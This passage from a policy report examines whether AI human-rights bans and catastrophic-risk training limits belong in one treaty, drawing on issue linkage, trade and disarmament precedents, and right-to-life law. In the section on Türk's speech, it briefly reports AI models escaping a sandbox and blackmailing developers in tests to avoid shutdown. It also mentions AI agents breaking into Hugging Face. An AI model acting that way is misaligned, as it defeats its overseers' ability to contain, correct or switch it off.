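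The EU also has a shared legislature, which allowed it to add the new bans quickly. The Commission did not include them in its proposal of November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Council introduced a ban in its negotiating position of March 2026 and that the Parliament put forward a similar one. Nine months later the bans applied in all 27 member states. The Council could adopt them by a qualified majority, so a government that voted against them would still have been bound. By contrast, every party to the Council of Europe's convention must accept an amendment before it takes effect.

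A legislature that can add bans quickly can also weaken them. The law that banned nudification apps also delayed the high-risk rules for recorded-video searches by 16 months. If a treaty required unanimous consent to amendments, any one government could block a new ban or stop the others from weakening an existing one.

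## When linking issues helps or hinders agreement

Unlike an EU law, a treaty binds only the states that choose to join it, so every state that is essential to a combined treaty must prefer the whole text to no agreement. Adding human rights bans to a treaty on catastrophic risk could raise or lower the chance that these states will. Negotiation scholars use the term "issue linkage" for negotiating two subjects together so that agreement on one depends on agreement on the other.

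### How a second subject changes a deal

Between 1969 and 1972, President Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States. In *Entangling Alliances*, Musgrave (2010) describes how Nixon secured these limits by linking textiles to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture that the United States still occupied. Japan disliked the textile deal but wanted Okinawa back. Nixon refused to make a similar link with Taiwan, although Taiwanese exports threatened the same American industry and he had comparable leverage.

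Tollison and Willett (1979) observed in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* that most of the well-publicised linkages of the time seemed to be attempts by strong countries to extend their power from one subject to another. They proposed a further reason for linkage, drawn from the economics of exchange. Two governments can swap concessions, as two traders swap goods, because each values what it receives more than what it gives up.

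Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the subjects of a negotiation as something negotiators can choose. In his analysis, adding a subject can create or enlarge the "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or give one side more of the gains. Sebenius warned that extra subjects also bring complexity, costs and a need for more information.

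### Two examples with numbers

Suppose states A and B are negotiating a treaty with a rights part, which bans mass surveillance, and a catastrophic-risk part, which limits training. The numbers are each government's estimate of what it would gain compared with having no agreement.

| | Rights part | Catastrophic-risk part | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1: state A | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Example 1: state B | −1 | +3 | +2 |
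| Example 2: state A | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Example 2: state B | −4 | +2 | −2 |

In the first example, B would reject a separate rights treaty and A would reject a separate catastrophic-risk treaty. A treaty combining the two leaves each state with a gain of 2, so both would agree to it. The states must accept both parts, because if B could opt out of the rights part, A would lose its reason to accept the training limit.

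In the second example, both states would sign the catastrophic-risk part alone. Linking it to the rights part leads B to reject both, because B would lose 4 on rights and gain only 2 on catastrophic risk.

A could offer B money or technology to accept the second package. If the offer were worth more than 2 to B, B would prefer the package to no deal. But if the catastrophic-risk part is available alone, B needs at least 4 to accept the rights part as well, and A would pay at most 3 for it. A would therefore have to convince B that it would refuse the catastrophic-risk part alone. Then a payment of 2.5 would leave A with 1.5 and B with 0.5. A would do slightly better than under the catastrophic-risk part alone, and B would do worse. If B rejected the package anyway and A kept its word, neither would have a training limit.

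A state that gains *r* from the rights part of the treaty and *c* from the catastrophic-risk part accepts the package if *r* + *c* > 0. Linking the parts makes agreement possible when neither could pass alone but *r* + *c* is positive for every state the treaty needs. It prevents agreement when one part could pass alone but *r* + *c* is negative for a necessary state. If both parts could pass alone, linking them is unnecessary.

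### What the examples leave out

The examples assume that states keep their promises. In the first, B loses 1 by obeying the surveillance ban, so it would do best to sign the package and then secretly ignore the ban. If B obeys with probability *p*, and A gets nothing from the rights part when B cheats, A's expected gain is 3*p* − 1, so A should sign only if *p* is above one third. A's own promise to limit training is easier to check, at least for large data centres, so the exchange favours B, whose promise is harder to check.

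The numbers also describe the preferences of governments, which may differ from those of their residents or legislatures. B's residents might welcome a surveillance ban that their interior ministry counts as a loss of 4, but they don't take part in the talks. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and some senators who would accept a training limit might reject a ban that restricts American police. In Musgrave's model, a legislature and a foreign government each have a veto, and a president can sometimes satisfy both by combining two deadlocked subjects. A president can also keep a subject off the agenda, as Nixon did with Taiwan.

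Protection for whistleblowers makes a training limit easier to enforce, and including rights might win the treaty more public support. But negotiators can't always add these two gains together, because extra subjects can also make a larger group of states harder to hold together. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models countries linked by trade and cross-border pollution. Requiring them to negotiate on both subjects together helps cooperation or makes no difference in some cases, but hinders it in others. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that the pioneers of the theory had already stressed the added cost of negotiating.

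### Evidence from trade agreements

Musgrave calls the evidence on linkage mixed. One study he cites found little sign that creditors use threats of trade retaliation to make governments repay their debts. The evidence for linkage is stronger in talks that combine several kinds of trade.

In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade from 1970 to 1999. Her statistical analysis found that governments opened their farm markets significantly more when the agenda formally tied agriculture to other subjects. Davis argued that a broad agenda gives exporters in other industries a reason to lobby against protection for farmers. Japan, for example, had long resisted American demands to import rice, but accepted limited imports in the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks that ended in 1993.

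A combined AI treaty may lack a lobby like Japan's manufacturers, who wanted foreign markets and could put pressure on their own government. It is hard to identify an equally powerful group in China that would gain enough from a limit on AI training to press the police to give up surveillance.

*Trading Human Rights* (Hafner-Burton, 2005) used data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002 to compare trade agreements with enforceable clauses, which tie benefits to respect for human rights, with trade agreements that merely mention rights and with ordinary human rights treaties. Agreements with enforceable clauses were often followed by less repression, while the other two types brought no systematic improvement. However, repressive governments may avoid agreements with enforceable clauses. *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited* (Spilker and Böhmelt, 2013)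 argued that these clauses make much less difference after accounting for which states choose to join.

Even if Hafner-Burton is right, her result supports linking use bans to trade more than to training limits, because a government can withdraw a tariff cut from a repressive partner at a modest cost to itself and without endangering its own people.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The best-known political bargain between security and human rights is the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other European country. The Soviet Union wanted acceptance of Europe's postwar frontiers. Western governments wanted commitments on human rights, family reunification, travel and access to information. Each side got much of what it wanted by accepting something it disliked.

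The Final Act was a political agreement rather than a treaty, and it created no new legal obligations. Soviet leaders may have agreed to the rights provisions partly because they expected to ignore them. Dissidents in Moscow formed a group in 1976 to monitor compliance, but the authorities arrested its leading members, and it disbanded in 1982. Even so, activists across Eastern Europe used the text to criticise their governments, and Western diplomats could regularly raise individual cases at later review meetings. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that this pressure helped to bring down communist rule, but the Final Act's contribution is difficult to separate from the effects of the Soviet economy and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

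Helsinki is only a partial precedent for a combined AI treaty, because the Final Act did not limit weapons. Its main military measure was a promise to give notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles separately, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed troop cuts in Vienna. Giving notice of manoeuvres is much more like warning other states about AI incidents than like prohibiting AI training.

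Another attempt to link rights to a different subject failed in the same year. In the Trade Act of 1974, the US Congress made normal tariffs for communist countries conditional on freedom to emigrate. The Soviet Union responded in January 1975 by refusing to bring a 1972 trade agreement into force. Jewish emigration, which Congress particularly wanted to protect, fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, although it had begun to fall before the law passed. The Soviet government was in a similar position to state B in the second example, because it valued the trade agreement less than its control over who could leave.

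### State interests in late 2026

The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse writes in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that most frontier developers are in the United States or China, while the EU has the strongest commitment to regulating AI by human rights standards. The states best placed to limit frontier training are therefore not the ones most likely to insist on banning certain uses of AI.

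| | Frontier developers | Rights commitments | Position on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of them | Signed but has not ratified the Council of Europe's convention; outside UNESCO from January 2027 | Talks with China; opposes global regulation |
| China | Most of the others | Supported UNESCO's Recommendation; took no part in the Council of Europe's talks | Talks with the United States; says AI must stay under human control |
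| European Union | Few | Ratified the convention; bans several uses in the AI Act | Regulates the largest models |
| Norway | None of the leading ones | Signed but has not ratified the convention | Led the September call for control with Finland |

China's support for the UNESCO text shows that an endorsement can require little of a government. Risse describes Chinese social credit as a mixture of local experiments, company compliance systems and national blacklists, without a single national score. He still thinks China is generally moving toward automated evaluation of citizens, with few ways to challenge it. He also describes how police in Xinjiang use AI to monitor and detain Uyghurs.

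American and Chinese leaders have discussed a much narrower agenda than a combined treaty would need. In May 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their September summit they agreed that the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits", with the next meeting by November, and that they would create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

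The Chinese release on the summit listed AI among eight outcomes that also included tariffs, narcotics, Iran and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) mentions no human rights commitment.

Even the incident channel between the US and China needs work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to warn each other. One likely reason for a warning is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Other experts in the article did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive AI governance.

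The agenda grew slightly in November. Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the 19 November meeting, Xi Jinping called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

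Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend their governments' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it appeared in no written statement afterwards, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not describe their content or give a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

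None of this commits either country to stop training or releasing a dangerous model. In September Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* by Anthony Aguirre (2026), head of the campaign group Future of Life Institute. In Shenzhen he again opposed "globalist regulation". A bilateral deal might not count as globalist regulation, but a treaty with an independent supervisor probably would.

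### What the two governments would probably trade

Neither government has said how it values the two kinds of prohibition, so we can only infer where each fits in the examples. China probably resembles state B in the second example. Xi's concern about human control suggests that China would gain something from rules on catastrophic risk, while the surveillance in Xinjiang suggests that his government would lose a great deal from a real ban on such surveillance.

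The United States does not fit state A. It might like to see China dismantle its surveillance systems, but the US government's contract dispute with Anthropic suggests that it would also see a binding ban as a loss. If both governments lose from the rights part, adding it can only make the package less attractive to them.

A training limit might not pass on its own either. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in October that the United States has a lead to protect and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each country could gain from warnings about accidents but still see a training limit as a loss.

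Access to chips is more likely than a surveillance ban to influence China's decision. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Beijing was also trying to prevent further export controls before a trade truce expires in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The United States could offer chips in return for a training limit, but more chips would make the limit easier to break. Supplying the chips only to monitored data centres could reduce this risk.

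The EU probably gains from both parts, like state A in the second example. It also has leverage, because developers want European customers and chipmakers need ASML's machines. But European governments would have to risk that leverage on use bans when they could also use it on the training limit itself, or on trade.

A smaller rights part would be easier to include. If negotiators narrowed the surveillance ban until B lost only 1 instead of 4, B would gain 1 from the package in the second example. B would still prefer the catastrophic-risk part alone, which gives it 2, so A would have to insist on the package. Rules on children's safety or manipulation, two subjects from the Global Call's workshops, might also be easier for governments to accept than rules on their own police.

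### The cost of waiting for a package

The Uruguay Round also shows how linkage can hinder agreement. Governments planned to finish the talks in four years and accept the results as a single package. A dispute over agriculture prevented a deal in December 1990, and reaching one took another three years. The next round began in 2001 on the same principle but never produced its full package. Governments eventually reached separate agreements on customs procedures and fishing subsidies.

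A three-year delay would be more serious for frontier AI than for most trade. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given ability falls 27-fold in three years. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow abilities that now take about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to what the developer with 10,000 chips would use in 90 days. Negotiators could lower the limit before signing, but they couldn't undo the training done while they negotiated rules on police cameras.

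Waiting for the package delays a catastrophic-risk treaty only if that treaty could pass alone, which it could not in the first example. But the package could still lose its value to B during the wait. If developers trained so many dangerous models in the meantime that B's gain from the training limit fell from 3 to below 1, that gain would no longer outweigh B's loss on rights.

Negotiations on a single subject can also be slow, as the talks on autonomous weapons show. Delay may even help if governments become more willing to act in the meantime. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September but announced joint ones in November, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. But a plan that depends on further incidents to change minds can work only if those incidents are survivable.

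The United States and China therefore have little reason to delay incident warnings or a training limit until there is agreement on use bans. If the security talks went first, supporters of use bans would lose a possible source of leverage, but they could still press for the bans in trade negotiations.

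## Whether human rights law lends legitimacy to a catastrophic-risk prohibition

Supporters of a combined treaty can argue, partly on legal grounds, that human rights would make a catastrophic-risk prohibition more legitimate. If states already have a duty to protect people from a foreseeable AI catastrophe, the treaty would only spell out what that duty requires. Human rights law does support a duty to regulate dangerous AI, but it doesn't identify which models a state must forbid. A treaty on frontier AI alone could rely on human rights law just as well.

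### The right-to-life argument

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue in four steps:

1. Many experts think AI might cause human extinction, though nobody can give a reliable probability.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. The principle comes mainly from environmental law, but it now extends to any existential risk.
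3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them arbitrarily.
4. States must therefore regulate AI development now, including development by private companies.

The second step is the most disputed. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that states understand the precautionary principle differently, and that on a weaker reading it permits restrictions without requiring them. They favor requiring developers to prove that a product is safe before selling it, but concede that this version lacks sufficient international support.

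The third step has firmer support in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019), which interprets the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Like the Committee's comment on withdrawal, it carries weight but does not formally bind states.

### Whether an AI catastrophe is foreseeable

Under General Comment 36, states must protect life from "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state may violate the Covenant even if nobody dies. When someone complains that the police failed to protect a particular person, the European Court of Human Rights has applied a stricter test, which requires that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk".

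Druzin and colleagues prefer the European cases on dangerous activities, such as *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*. In 1993 a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people who lived beside it, and the Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life. But experts had warned the authorities about methane at that tip two years earlier, and few warnings about AI are so specific.

They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a Human Rights Committee case about rising seas, but it helps them less than the citation suggests. The Committee found that Australia had violated the Torres Strait Islanders' rights to their homes and culture, but a majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because the threat was 10 to 15 years away and Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government might have much less time to prevent an AI catastrophe, perhaps only hours to contain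 an escaped model. On the other hand, sea-level rise is not in doubt, while experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all.

Foreseeability is easiest to show for a particular system. If a developer tells its government that, in tests, a model guided novices through making a dangerous virus, the government can hardly claim that it could not foresee the danger. A general ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP is harder to derive from the right to life, because most of the training runs it would stop might have harmed nobody.

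### What the duty requires, and of whom

A state's duty to protect life covers only reasonable measures that do not impose "disproportionate burdens" on it. According to Druzin and colleagues, the state must at least assess the risks and adopt rules on licensing, security and supervision, but courts leave it some freedom to choose the means. A government could therefore argue that compulsory testing, as in the EU AI Act, is enough to meet this duty.

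Critics of regulation, such as the law professor John McGinnis, object that AI's benefits are certain while the existential risk is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle who nonetheless accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. His argument is a good answer to anyone who wants no regulation, but it doesn't show how strict the rules should be. The hospital that wants to train a diagnostic model could also appeal to the right to life, and UNESCO's Recommendation encourages states to use AI to protect that right.

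The argument about states also applies to private developers. Human rights law places no direct obligations on companies, but General Comment 36 requires states to protect people from threats from "private persons and entities". The right to life also has no exemption for defence or national security. It applies in wartime, and states may not suspend it in an emergency.

The argument becomes weaker when the victims live abroad. The Human Rights Committee expects a state to control activities on its territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on lives elsewhere. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of environmental damage in 2017. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected an attempt by six young people in Portugal to hold 32 other countries responsible for the effects of their greenhouse gas emissions.

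The Covenant is hardest to apply to the United States and China, the two most important states for frontier AI. The United States has ratified it but has long maintained that the treaty's duties apply only on American territory. China signed it in 1998 but never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life binds both countries anyway because it is also customary law. However, the customary rule against arbitrary killing is much better established than a customary duty to regulate an uncertain technology. Neither country allows individuals to complain to the Committee, so a Kenyan who feared an American model could not take the case there.

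### Autonomous weapons and weapons of mass destruction

General Comment 36 comes closest to a catastrophic-risk prohibition in its paragraph on autonomous weapons. The Committee believes states should not develop and put into operation weapons that lack "human compassion and judgment" unless it is established that their use would respect the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon. Negotiators could adapt the rule to frontier AI by forbidding the release of a model until its developer has shown that it is safe. The wording is less useful for restricting training, because "developed and put into operation" leaves unclear whether development alone would be wrong.

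Human Rights Watch links these weapons to the human rights bans by arguing that developing and training AI-based autonomous weapons would probably require mass surveillance, which violates the right to privacy. That may be true of a drone that targets named individuals, but a drone that attacks any vehicle in a given area would not need personal data.

The next paragraph of General Comment 36 calls the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction incompatible with respect for the right to life. It requires states to prevent the spread of these weapons and refrain from developing them, but adds "all in accordance with their international obligations". According to InDepthNews, the Committee cites the main disarmament treaties in a footnote, including the nuclear ban. The detailed rules therefore come from those treaties. A catastrophic-risk prohibition has no such treaty behind it yet, so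 a new agreement on frontier AI might give the right to life more support than it gets in return.

The UN Human Rights Committee was cautious about going further. During the drafting debate, its chair reminded members that the comment was about the right to life, not weapons of mass destruction. The Committee had already warned about such weapons in its *CCPR General Comment No. 14* of 1984, in language that LCNP, an American lawyers' group opposed to nuclear weapons, considers less emphatic than the later comment's. The nuclear powers kept their weapons after both comments.

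### Türk's speech and the Human Rights Council's response

In *HRC63*, his statement at the opening of the UN Human Rights Council's session on 7 September, Türk (2026) shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its test environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, notes precedents for both: one of OpenAI's models had broken out of a sandbox in July, and more than one laboratory had reported blackmail in tests.

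The UN rights chief said that, at a minimum, countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should unite around "agreed red lines" (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, 2026). He also asked for independent verification and promised to write to AI companies.

The speech only partly supports a combined treaty. Türk went straight from existential risk to AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment, and later, in a passage about protest and free expression, he condemned digital surveillance in Angola, Myanmar and Serbia. But he did not propose one treaty for all these issues, or say that the right to life already requires the red lines. His appeal to countries that host AI or supply its parts suggests an agreement among a few states rather than a universal one.

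The Human Rights Council did not take up the red lines on dangerous AI in the resolution it adopted by consensus in early October. Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* reports that under the resolution, AI must comply with international law from manufacture to use, humans must oversee decisions that involve AI, and states should ban applications that fail to respect human rights. The article mentions no limit on dangerous capabilities. The Council will discuss AI again in June, and Türk's office is to submit a report within a year.

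Egypt and Bangladesh led the resolution. The Egyptian outlet Elbalad News emphasises the right to development, decent work, and helping poorer countries build their own AI skills. It calls the text the UN Human Rights Council's first to deal with AI and human rights as a whole. That qualification is fair, because the Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025) had already covered digital technology more generally.

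The United States was not part of the consensus. GCHRAGD's *Oral Update by High Commissioner Volker Turk* (2025) records that it had withdrawn from the Council. China was a member and did not block the text, but Council resolutions are not binding, and this one apparently let each government decide which applications fail the test.

### Three meanings of legitimacy

When people call a treaty legitimate, they may mean that many states have joined it, that those it affects had a fair say, or that it has sound legal grounds. Human rights law could make a catastrophic-risk prohibition more legitimate in one of these senses but not in another.

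Bans on uses of AI such as social scoring would add little to the legal grounds for a catastrophic-risk prohibition. Negotiators could cite the right to life in the preamble of a frontier AI treaty without mentioning social scoring. A ban on social scoring rests mainly on other rights, such as privacy and equality, so it doesn't strengthen the case for a training limit.

A combined treaty would probably add legitimacy mainly by making the procedure fairer. Rights groups and countries without an AI industry would have a stronger claim to take part in talks that covered police cameras and welfare scores than in talks about chips alone. Scrutiny from both would improve the Scher draft, which leaves the main decisions to the United States and China. But governments could also invite them to talks on frontier AI alone.

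The effect on membership is uncertain. The Egyptian account of the October resolution suggests that many developing countries want technology and training from an AI agreement. A surveillance ban offers them neither, and might deter governments that already use the banned systems from joining.

### Landmines and nuclear weapons

Two disarmament treaties show how much a humanitarian case can advance a prohibition that the most powerful states oppose. Campaigners and sympathetic governments promoted both by emphasising what the weapons do to people. Their case rested more on the laws of war than on human rights law, so the comparison is only approximate.

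| | Landmine ban | Nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 1997 | 2017 |
| Parties | About 161, down from 166 | 74 at the end of 2025 |
| Main states outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | All nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member |
| Recent departures | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | None |
| Weapons destroyed under the treaty | More than 55 million stockpiled mines | None |

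The landmine ban achieved much more, partly because many states that owned mines joined it. It also had some influence, though limited, on states that had not joined. The United States, for example, promised in 2014 and again in 2022 not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, but in 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which was a party to the ban.

The nuclear ban has had no comparable effect on the states that possess the weapons. A catastrophic-risk prohibition without the United States and China would have the same weakness, because most of its members would be giving up something they could not build. Wide membership matters more for bans on use. Almost any government can buy face-recognition software, so each new party to a surveillance ban restricts a police force that might otherwise use it.

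The recent departures from the landmine ban also show that humanitarian principles may not keep states in a treaty when they feel threatened. All five states that left border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for that. According to GCHRAGD, Türk warned that the five decisions weakened the treaty's protection for everyone. States that agreed to limit AI training would face similar pressure from a rival outside the agreement.

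### Objections from both sides

Some rights advocates fear that talk of extinction will draw attention away from the people AI already harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.

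That is reassuring about public opinion, but diplomats have limited time and must choose what to negotiate. The Global Call's workshops left out social scoring and mass surveillance. The opposite happened at the Human Rights Council, where Türk's mention of existential risk led to no reported limit on dangerous AI. Either subject can crowd out the other, depending on who takes part. Separate working groups within one negotiation would reduce the problem if governments sent enough people to both.

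Security specialists have the opposite worry, that rights language will make a safety rule look like a weapon against particular governments. When Türk called for red lines, for example, he used the same speech to criticise China over Xinjiang and Tibet, and the United States over deaths in immigration custody. Officials in either country who disliked the red lines could dismiss them as further criticism of their government.

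Supporters can reply that countries in more than one camp use rights language. On 5 October the Human Rights Council adopted by consensus a resolution on access for all groups, including older people, which China had proposed on behalf of 47 countries. Global Times' *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026) reports that the resolution also calls for "safety and security" in the development of new digital technologies. But it contained no demands on the Chinese police, so it doesn't show that Beijing would accept a surveillance ban.

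The right to life is less divisive than most rights, because no government openly claims that it may let its companies endanger millions of people. The nuclear ban's preamble refers to human rights law without adding any rules on policing or censorship. Negotiators of a frontier AI treaty could cite the right to life in its preamble without adding such rules either, and governments that reject scrutiny of their police would then have less reason to object.

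## Framework conventions with optional protocols

A government that would accept limits on AI training but not on its own police's use of AI could still join the same treaty as a government with the opposite preferences. Negotiators would put the two kinds of prohibition in separate protocols and include in the convention itself only what both governments accept. States have used this design in treaties on weapons, pollution and medicine. How well it would work for AI depends largely on how many protocols each state must accept.

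### The two steps

The convention comes first and normally sets objectives and broad commitments, such as a duty to take "measures" against a problem (Villalobos and Maas, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, 2024). These commitments bind the parties even while they remain vague. The convention also creates institutions, usually a Conference of the Parties and an administrative secretariat.

Protocols are the second step, and each can have its own members, starting date, amendment procedure and exit rules. Most protocols admit only states that have also joined the convention, but drafters can relax this rule. The United States never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but in 2002 it ratified the convention's protocols on children in armed conflict and the sale of children, which are open to states that have only signed the convention. A similar clause in an AI convention would let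 the US Senate approve a limit on AI training without approving general human rights duties.

### Ozone, weapons and biomedicine

The table compares three framework conventions, each with one of its protocols.

| | Ozone layer | Conventional weapons | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Vienna, March 1985 | Geneva, October 1980 | Oviedo, April 1997 |
| In force | September 1988 | December 1983 | December 1999 |
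| Parties | 198 | 128 | About 30 |
| Protocol | Montreal, September 1987 | Blinding lasers, October 1995 | Human cloning, January 1998 |
| In force | January 1989 | July 1998 | March 2001 |
| Parties | 198 | About 110 | About two dozen |
| Protocols a party must accept | None | At least two | None |

The ozone treaties are the best example of general duties followed by strict limits. In 1985 governments promised to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer but could not agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying it. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and the parties later agreed to phase them out.

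Negotiators of a limit on AI training could copy several rules from the Montreal Protocol. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from parties that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption, so early members would not be bound while the main users stayed out. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits for every party, including those that vote against. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined.

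Even so, scientists reported new emissions of a banned CFC in 2018 and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The protocol also had the advantage that chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas an AI developer that gives up its most powerful model may have nothing comparable to sell.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began with three protocols, covering fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins. This rules out purely symbolic membership, but a state can still avoid the protocol it most dislikes. The United States joined in 1995 with the protocols on fragments and mines. It accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons only in 2009, and Israel has never accepted it.

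The Oviedo Convention is the closest precedent for adding a ban on a dangerous technology to a human rights treaty. The Council of Europe opened it for signature two months after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, and added a protocol against human cloning nine months later. The protocol forbids any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, even for medical reasons.

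Germany and the United Kingdom have signed neither the Oviedo Convention nor its cloning protocol. Germany considered the convention too permissive about research on people who cannot consent, while the United Kingdom considered it too restrictive about research on embryos. The United States and Japan took part in the negotiations but did not join either treaty. A country that supported the cloning ban but objected to the convention could not ratify the ban without also ratifying the convention.

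A parallel attempt at the United Nations to ban human cloning failed because governments tried to settle two questions together. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide ban on cloning to produce a child, a practice hardly any government defended. But the United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. The talks ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration that passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. With separate protocols, states could have banned cloning to produce a child while they continued to argue about research on embryos.

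### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The parties to the conventional weapons treaty decide by consensus, so one state can block negotiations on a protocol from starting. In 2021 their review conference failed to open negotiations on autonomous weapons because Russia, the United States and others objected, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

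Supporters of a ban had some reason for hope before the November 2026 review conference. An expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The report set out elements for an instrument, and campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to turn them into a protocol (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026)). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations, according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

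About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The mandate avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* quotes a diplomat who attended as saying that the military powers created many obstacles to a protocol, but it "remains a possibility".

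The consensus rule also disrupted ordinary business. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and procedural disputes prevented the conference from reviewing how states implement the existing convention. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* reports that a similar Russian objection at the parties' 2023 meeting took up more than a day and kept observers and civil society out of the few working sessions.

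A consensus rule is hard to justify for a protocol that binds only the states that join it. Russia could stay out of an autonomous weapons protocol, as Israel has stayed out of the one on incendiary weapons, but the rule also lets it stop other countries from adopting one. Defenders of consensus argue that it keeps the countries with the weapons in the talks. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban would do little if only countries that don't make autonomous weapons joined it. The rule can also protect high standards. In 2011, about 50 states blocked a cluster munitions protocol because it was weaker than a ban that many of them had already joined outside the convention.

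These are good reasons to seek broad agreement, but not to give every state a veto. An AI convention could let two-thirds of its parties adopt the text of a protocol, which would then bind only those that ratified it. This would help supporters of a surveillance ban more than supporters of a training limit, which would still depend on the United States and China.

### Proposals for an AI framework convention

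The Council of Europe's AI convention already has some of this structure, because its preamble allows for further instruments, though it doesn't list any or set a timetable. Villalobos and Maas doubt that this convention is the right starting point, partly because of its exemptions and partly because many countries had little say in it. They compare it with the Council's 2001 cybercrime convention, which Brazil joined only in 2022 and India declined to join, in part because neither had helped to negotiate it.

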